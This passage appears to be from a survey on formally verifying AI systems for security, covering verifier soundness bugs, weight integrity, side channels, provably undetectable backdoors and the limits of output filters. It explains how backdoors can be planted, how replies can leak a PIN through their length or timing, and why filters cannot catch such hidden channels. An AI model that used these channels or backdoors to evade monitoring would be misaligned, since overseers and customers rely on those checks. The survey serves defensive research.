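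*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the kind of error it is meant to catch. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). They proved in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant, that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. It accepted all 456 certificates they tried, for networks with 32 and 137 ReLUs. It took about 25 seconds per certificate, where Marabou's checker took a few hundredths of a second or less, and it made the whole process between four and five times slower. They also had to switch off some of Marabou's shortcuts, which larger networks need.

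Checkers contain errors in practice. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, studied the logic solvers that many security analyses rely on and found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. Philipp had AI agents write replacement checkers with correctness proofs, using the proof assistant Isabelle and a verifier for Rust programs. A test of one replacement showed that its proof did not cover the printed verdict. With two exit commands swapped, the program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp extended the proof to cover the verdict and published a list of what users still have to trust.

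### One definition for running and proving

A checked certificate applies only to the file that was verified, and that file may not match the program that people run. Developers usually train a network in one system and export it to another format for the verifier. Some exporters record only the operations that a single run performed, so they miss any branch that the run didn't take.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids the export by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean and using the same definition to run, train and verify them. This limits what it can prove. On 30 robustness properties of digit classifiers, bounds checked in Lean established 6, while an outside solver reported 13 that Lean hadn't checked. Even the 6 relied on fast computer arithmetic that Lean's core can't reason about. TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but it assumes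 that their code matches its definitions.

### Violations planted in advance

Most verifiers don't produce certificates, and a checker for one kind of certificate often can't read another. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sorts verifiers into four groups by the kind of evidence they construct. If a verifier doesn't produce certificates, the bank can at least test it on problems with known answers.

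Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to contain 206 violations that ordinary attacks miss. They trained each network to be wrong at chosen points and right at the points that attacks usually find. Where they measured the distance, the chosen points were less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly. Because each of these problems contains a known violation, any verifier that reports a proof for one has a bug.

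α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported such proofs, and both for the same reason. They shared a software library that mishandled one type of layer, which averages neighbouring values. It assumed that the averaging windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of Marabou also failed, on networks that included transformers. In that year's competition it had reported proofs for an entire transformer benchmark, which the organisers later found to be unsound.

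### From pounds to the network's own numbers

The theorem about the bank's score covers amounts between 0 and 1. Customers request amounts in pounds, so a program has to convert them, perhaps by dividing by £10,000. The earlier rule that refused amounts from 0.4 up to 0.5 would then refuse requests from £4,000 up to £5,000. If a developer later changes the divisor to £20,000 but leaves the rule in pounds unchanged, the theorem about the network stays true but no longer guarantees protection in the deployed system, because amounts from 0.4 up to 0.5 now correspond to requests from £8,000 up to £10,000, which the rule doesn't refuse.

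*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect these two kinds of statement. Network verifiers can't reason about the surrounding program. Proof assistants can, but the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. People therefore tend to write the same requirement in several languages and judge by eye that the versions agree.

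Their tool, Vehicle, lets the developer write the requirement once, in ordinary units. The example is a car on a road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind and a sensor that may be wrong by 0.25 metres. A neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings, $p$ and $q$, and outputs a change in velocity $v$. The requirement is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

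$$-1.25<v+2p-q<1.25.$$

The network's inputs are scaled readings, $x_0=(p+4)/8$ and $x_1=(q+4)/8$. Vehicle substitutes these and asks Marabou whether, with both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625, either of these can happen:

$$16x_0-8x_1+v\le2.75\qquad\text{or}\qquad16x_0-8x_1+v\ge5.25.$$

Few people could tell that these numbers describe a road, so it helps that nobody has to write them by hand. If Marabou finds that neither can happen, Vehicle exports the original requirement to the proof assistant Agda. A separate proof in Agda shows that any controller that meets the requirement keeps the car on the road, provided the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time.

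Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translation into verifier queries is correct, but they did not prove this for the export back to Agda. Agda also accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, although they hope to use certificates instead. Vehicle assumes exact real arithmetic, so it does not solve the rounding problem. It also works only for requirements that someone can write down, which rules out most properties of language.

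### Weights that change after the proof

Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, a short value that changes if the file does. If someone retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version. The bank should also store a hash of the network with every proof that depends on particular weights, and compare it with the hash of the deployed network whenever the software loads that network.

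Like retraining, quantisation changes a network's weights, because it stores them with fewer bits to save memory. Suppose a balance $s$ reaches the output by three routes with weights 0.6, 0.6 and $-1.2$, which cancel. Rounded to the nearest quarter, the weights become 0.5, 0.5 and $-1.25$, so the output contains $-0.25s$. The bank therefore has to verify the quantised network. This can be hard in theory because verification must account for the rounding. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for floating-point numbers with a fixed range of exponents, the memory needed grows only polynomially, but verification may still be slow.

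A differential privacy guarantee still holds after quantisation if the rounding uses no private data, because it is then only post-processing of the finished weights. Many quantisation methods, however, choose their rounding by running the network on sample data. If the samples are the bank's old customer messages, the guarantee no longer covers the quantised network.

A hash of the file can't detect changes in memory after loading. A hardware fault can flip a single bit, and attackers can sometimes cause flips by accessing neighbouring memory cells very rapidly. In the 32-bit form of the weight $-1$ in the bank's score, flipping the sign bit gives $+1$, so the score becomes $x+2s$. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent gives $-0.5$ and a score of $x+0.5s$. Using error-correcting memory and periodically rehashing the loaded weights is more practical than verifying the network again for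 every possible flip. A network with 13,000 32-bit weights has 416,000 possible single-bit flips, and few would leave the cancellation exact.

### Evidence of which weights are running

If another company runs the network, the bank can't compute the hash itself. Attested hardware, which Xie and colleagues used to seal their router, can sign a statement that identifies the program and the weights it has loaded. The bank then has to trust the chip's maker and the program that measured the weights. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, the slowdown from using attested hardware was below 7% for most typical language model requests.

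Zero-knowledge proofs of inference let the bank check a reply mathematically instead of trusting the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply it sends a proof that the committed weights, applied to the bank's input, give that output. These proofs work in whole-number arithmetic, so the company has to convert the network first, and any theorem about its behaviour has to be about the converted version. They also take far more computation than relying on the chip. The system zkLLM, published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Because proofs take so long to produce, the bank might ask for them on only a few replies chosen at random.

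Such a proof lets the bank check that the company ran the right network without seeing the company's weights. It doesn't hide the bank's data from the company, so the company could still have kept a copy of the PIN.

### Time and length

Even with the right weights and exact arithmetic, a network can leak secrets through something other than its output, such as the time it takes to reply. In the bank's score network, the second neuron computes $h_2=\max(0,s)$, which is 0 only when the balance is 0. If the software skips multiplications by zero to save time, as some does, a shop that can time the reply precisely enough could recognise an empty account, even though the score is exactly $x$ for every customer.

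Language models give larger timing signals. Many services keep intermediate results for text they have recently processed, so a request that begins the same way gets a faster reply. If customers share this store, an attacker can test a guess about how someone else's request began by sending the guess and timing the reply. Giving each customer a separate store prevents this, but the service then has to repeat some work.

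Reply length is even easier to observe, and Fairoze and colleagues recovered secrets from it. If replies can be anything from 1 to 500 tokens long, one reply's length can carry up to 9 bits, so two replies are enough to leak a four-digit PIN. Padding each reply to a multiple of 100 tokens leaves five possible lengths, so an attacker would need at least six replies. Padding every reply to 500 tokens and sending it on a fixed schedule closes both the length and timing channels, but then every reply takes as long as the longest one.

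## Known limits on proving neural systems secure

Better tools may close many of the gaps between proofs and deployed systems. Other gaps will remain, because researchers have proved that no efficient method can close them or because nobody can write down the statement to be proved. But every theorem about such a limit has assumptions, and several apply more narrowly than their titles suggest.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

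A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a network's output. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a network that approves loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about the backdoors that company could hide in the network.

The first theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version. Someone with the key can slightly change any loan application to flip the decision on it. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one application on which the backdoored network and the original disagree, so the bank's attack tests would not find the backdoor. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

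The second theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network of this kind from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The dishonest company can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheat only in its choice of random numbers. A proof that it followed the algorithm is therefore enough only if the proof also covers those numbers or the bank supplies them.

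The theorem also limits network verifiers. An efficient verifier that approves a network only if small changes to an input never flip the decision will reject every backdoored network. If it approved even 5% of honest networks, its approval would distinguish them from backdoored ones with an advantage of 0.05, which the theorem rules out. So it must also reject nearly all honest networks, including any that are robust. Unlike the NP-completeness of verification, which concerns the hardest networks, this result concerns the networks that honest training usually produces.

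*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor produces pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling backdoored networks from honest ones. When the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, that advantage is 0.1, which is small but not negligible. Because the two kinds of network are so alike, nearly all honest networks also contain such pairs, although nobody can find them efficiently, so a verifier can't prove that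 the pairs are absent.

None of this covers the large language models that banks use. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that applies to some language models, but it needs a cryptographic tool that is far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs. For modern image classifiers, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents its claim of undetectability as a conjecture, because a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

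A proof that treats the network as hostile already covers every backdoor, so these theorems don't weaken it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorems assume a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only slip bad examples into the bank's fine-tuning data has less power. Suppose the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the network only through the labels on those examples. If the network can learn that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't provide a way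 to obtain them or to notice that a backdoor exists.

Sometimes the bank can protect itself from a backdoor without knowing whether the network has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that works when the right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. For an input $x^*$, the software picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, runs the network on both, and extends the straight line between the two answers to estimate the answer at $x^*$. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input, so a network that is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs will usually answer correctly at both points. An attacker therefore gains little by corrupting the network's answer at $x^*$ itself.

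The basic theorem loses precision. With $n$ inputs, it gives answers accurate to within $\delta$ if most of the network's answers are accurate to within $\delta/20n$. To value a loan to within £100 from 1,000 inputs, the theorem requires most of the network's answers to be right to within half a penny. A second method loses much less precision but assumes that the noise in the true values is harmless.

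Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about the network except its accuracy, which the bank can measure. But they also assume that the true answers are close to a function of a known, simple kind, and they show that no method of this sort works for every distribution. The assumption about the true answers might be reasonable for loan values, but nobody knows of such a function for the right reply to a customer's letter.

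### Filters that can't keep up with the model

If the bank can't examine the network, it could filter the network's inputs or outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved several limits on this approach in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even on many machines at once. Under this assumption, for any source of harmless prompts with enough variety, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

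Two further theorems cover every efficient filter, including ones slower than the model, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. The theorem about output filters also covers filters more powerful than the model. Under this theorem, for every model there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard.

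These theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but not a good filter for the model the bank uses. Ball and colleagues admit that their models may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. Their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model is broader than what they prove.

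The output theorem is less contrived for secrecy than for harm in general, because an accomplice who can decode a PIN hidden in an ordinary-looking recipe is a realistic attacker, while an unknowable standard of harm is a strange thing to defend against. The theorem applies only when outputs are varied enough to hide information. If the filter allows only "correct" and "incorrect", each reply carries at most one bit, however capable the model is.

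A different limit applies even to filters with unlimited time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce every finite string. A filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for the rule "never output a program that would delete a file", so any filter that blocks all those programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

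This limit is easy to avoid in practice. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although finding it may be infeasible. Even a filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can make them very rarely. For any distribution of outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden output and rarely blocks a permitted one. A monitor that sees every action and can stop it can also perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions. For example, the bank can refuse to let a program delete a file even if it couldn't predict that the program would try.

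### A security game for AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general definition of security in the style of cryptography. A predicate $\varphi$ takes a prompt, a context and a result, and is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Security is defined by a game in which the attacker is given some set of powers, such as reading the model, changing its training data or adding text to its context, then chooses the prompt and wins if the result violates $\varphi$. A second predicate excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

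Systems also fail without an attacker. If the system satisfies $\varphi$ with probability at least $p$ when nobody interferes, the attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\Pr[\text{attacker wins}]-(1-p).$$

With $p=0.95$, an attacker who wins 12% of the time has an advantage of 0.07.

Villa and colleagues say that every confidentiality problem reduces to making the result satisfy $\varphi$. But $\varphi$ is checked on a single run, while noninterference is a property of pairs of runs. If $\varphi$ accepts both formal and informal greetings, the assistant can leak whether the PIN is even through its choice of greeting. To prevent this, $\varphi$ would have to rule out any choice of greeting that could depend on the PIN. A proof in this game can therefore be correct without ruling out the leaks that Fairoze and colleagues measured.

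### How much confidentiality training data can have

For training data, Villa and colleagues use a different game, which does compare two runs. The attacker chooses $n-1$ of the $n$ training records, and two candidates for the last one. A coin flip picks one candidate, and the system trains on it together with the other $n-1$ records. The attacker then reads the model and guesses which candidate was used. The system is secure if no attacker guesses correctly with probability above $\frac12+\varepsilon$.

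They argue that this conflicts with usefulness. Train a classifier on $n$ labelled pictures of cats and dogs, then swap the labels one picture at a time. Each swap can change the probability of a given answer by at most $2\varepsilon$, or the attacker could detect it. After $n$ swaps the labels are completely reversed. A classifier that was right with probability $p$ must now give its old answer with probability only $1-p$, so

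$$p-(1-p)\le 2n\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\le\tfrac12+n\varepsilon.$$

The argument assumes that the training algorithm does not use the labels' meanings, so it works equally well if the two labels are swapped. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, as cryptographers usually require, the classifier is hardly better than a coin flip.

This is right as far as it goes: nobody can learn from records while hiding each of them as well as encryption hides a message. But it doesn't show that confidentiality of training data is useless in general, because differential privacy asks for much less. With a privacy parameter of 0.1 for replacing one record, and $\delta=0$, an attacker in this game can be right with probability up to

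$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{1+e^{0.1}}\approx0.525,$$

which makes the game's $\varepsilon$ about 0.025. For 10,000 pictures the theorem then says that $p$ is at most 250.5, and every probability satisfies that. The bound only starts to mean something when the game's $\varepsilon$ is below $1/2n$, or 0.00005 here. That corresponds to a privacy parameter of about 0.0002, which is 10,000 times stricter than VaultGemma's 2.

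A small example shows that privacy and usefulness can coexist. Suppose a program can already separate the two animals and only has to learn which label means "cat". It counts the pictures whose labels match one of the two possible namings, adds noise of typical size 10, and adopts that naming if the total is above 5,000. One record changes the count by at most 1, so the privacy parameter is 0.1. The true count is either 0 or 10,000, so the noise causes a wrong choice with probability below $10^{-200}$.

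### Combining a generator with a filter

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports using filters. They split $\varphi$ into two conditions. A generator produces results meant to meet one condition, and a filter checks the other, replacing any result it rejects with an empty one. If the generator breaks its condition in at most 2% of attacks and the filter misjudges at most 3%, the combination fails in at most 5%, because it can fail only when the generator or the filter does.

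That last step needs an empty result to satisfy $\varphi$. Otherwise an attacker could violate $\varphi$ by making the generator propose something that the filter rightly rejects, because the customer would then get an empty result even though both parts had worked. Villa and colleagues don't say whether an empty result is acceptable, but if it is, an assistant that never answers counts as perfectly secure.

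Villa and colleagues resolve an apparent contradiction between this theorem and the one about output filters. They argue that Ball and colleagues change the model and the standard of harm together, giving the two a shared hidden channel that the filter can't read. They consider this incompatible with their own requirement that the system meet a given $\varphi$ when nobody attacks it. The theorems are compatible because one covers what follows if the bank has a reliable filter for its standard, while the other shows that for some standards no efficient filter is reliable.

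The bank can't tell from this which case it is in. The 3% in the example must hold against every efficient attacker, and nobody has proved such a figure for a filter that is itself a language model, such as FlowSeal's checker.

### "Reveals nothing inappropriate" is not a predicate

Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no program can implement $\varphi$. A definition can still use such a predicate, and one can prove that if two parts satisfy such predicates, the whole does too. But to apply the theorem, the bank has to show that its parts satisfy them, which requires specifying $\varphi$.

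Suppose the bank wants its assistant to reveal nothing inappropriate about customers' money troubles. A rule against mentioning arrears to anyone but the customer would block a letter to a landlord that the customer has asked for. A rule to disclose only what the customer has asked to disclose would allow the letter, but it doesn't settle what the assistant may disclose if the customer only wrote "please sort this out with my landlord". The bank can keep adding cases, and proving things about each new version will be as easy as before, but the proof won't show which cases are still missing.

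The strictest version can be unsafe too. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked output may be the warning someone needed. For example, an assistant forbidden to mention one customer's account to another person can't tell a daughter that somebody is emptying her father's savings. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state which errors it tolerates, how often, and against which adversary, and that named people have the authority to change it.

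### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think AI systems should come with proofs of safety in general, not only of secrecy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model.

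The best argument for this programme is that the alternatives are weak, since tests cover only the attacks that someone tried. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the way people use the system require, and it can make cautious assumptions where the modeller is unsure. The guarantee may also be probabilistic and rest on several world models at once. The proof about the bank's API key fits this description well, because its world model contains only two servers, a few message rules and a neural network that may output anything.

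Doubters can object that the API key is an easy case. A specification such as "no customer comes to harm through a disclosure" needs a model of landlords, relatives and employers. Ball and colleagues argue that sometimes the only way to judge how harmful an action would be is to carry it out in the world, in which case no model is enough. A very cautious model, in which any recipient might misuse any fact, will permit almost no messages. Attackers also look for whatever the model leaves out, such as the packet lengths missing from the symbolic model of Xie and colleagues' router.

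*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its priorities and says that sound world models "remain challenging to construct". It also describes another route, extracting what a network has learned and turning it into verified code. Its example of where this should and shouldn't work is a physicist, who can program a rocket-steering method they have discovered but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

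Supporters reply that machines could build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct it as they go. It cites methods that learn such models with a measurable error, which is an advance over writing a model by hand without measuring its error. But an attacker can push the system into situations that were rare or absent during learning, and a low average error is little evidence that the model is accurate in those situations.

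The programme therefore looks strong for specifications that involve only keys, payments and recipients, but weak for those that involve harm or appropriateness. More computing power would help with the verifier, but the dispute is about the specifications.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that the effort alone settled many of these questions in practice. That is changing now that AI can write tools such as Philipp's proof checkers and the network verifier vibecheck.

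Using AI to write proofs should help most where people already know what to prove but haven't had the time. Two candidates are CaMeL's interpreter and the relay code in Xie and colleagues' router, whose designers left such proofs to future work. Neither proof requires a new definition of security. The proof assistant checks each proof, so the bank doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it, as long as the bank trusts the proof assistant and has read the theorem.

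The limits above also apply to AI provers. An AI prover is an efficient algorithm, so if the lattice assumption holds, it can't certify the one-hidden-layer networks that other efficient verifiers can't certify. It also can't prove a false statement, such as that a PIN in the context has no effect at all on a language model's calculations.

It also can't check whether the theorem states the property the bank intended. Amer and colleagues note that even when code is written automatically, someone must still establish what its verification covers. Philipp's first proof, for example, did not cover the printed verdict. Philipp exposed that gap by breaking the program on purpose, and the bank can look for gaps in its specifications in a similar way. AI reduces the work this takes, too. The bank can ask an AI for an assistant that satisfies every line of the policy and still acts against the customer's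 interests, and measure how long it takes to get one.
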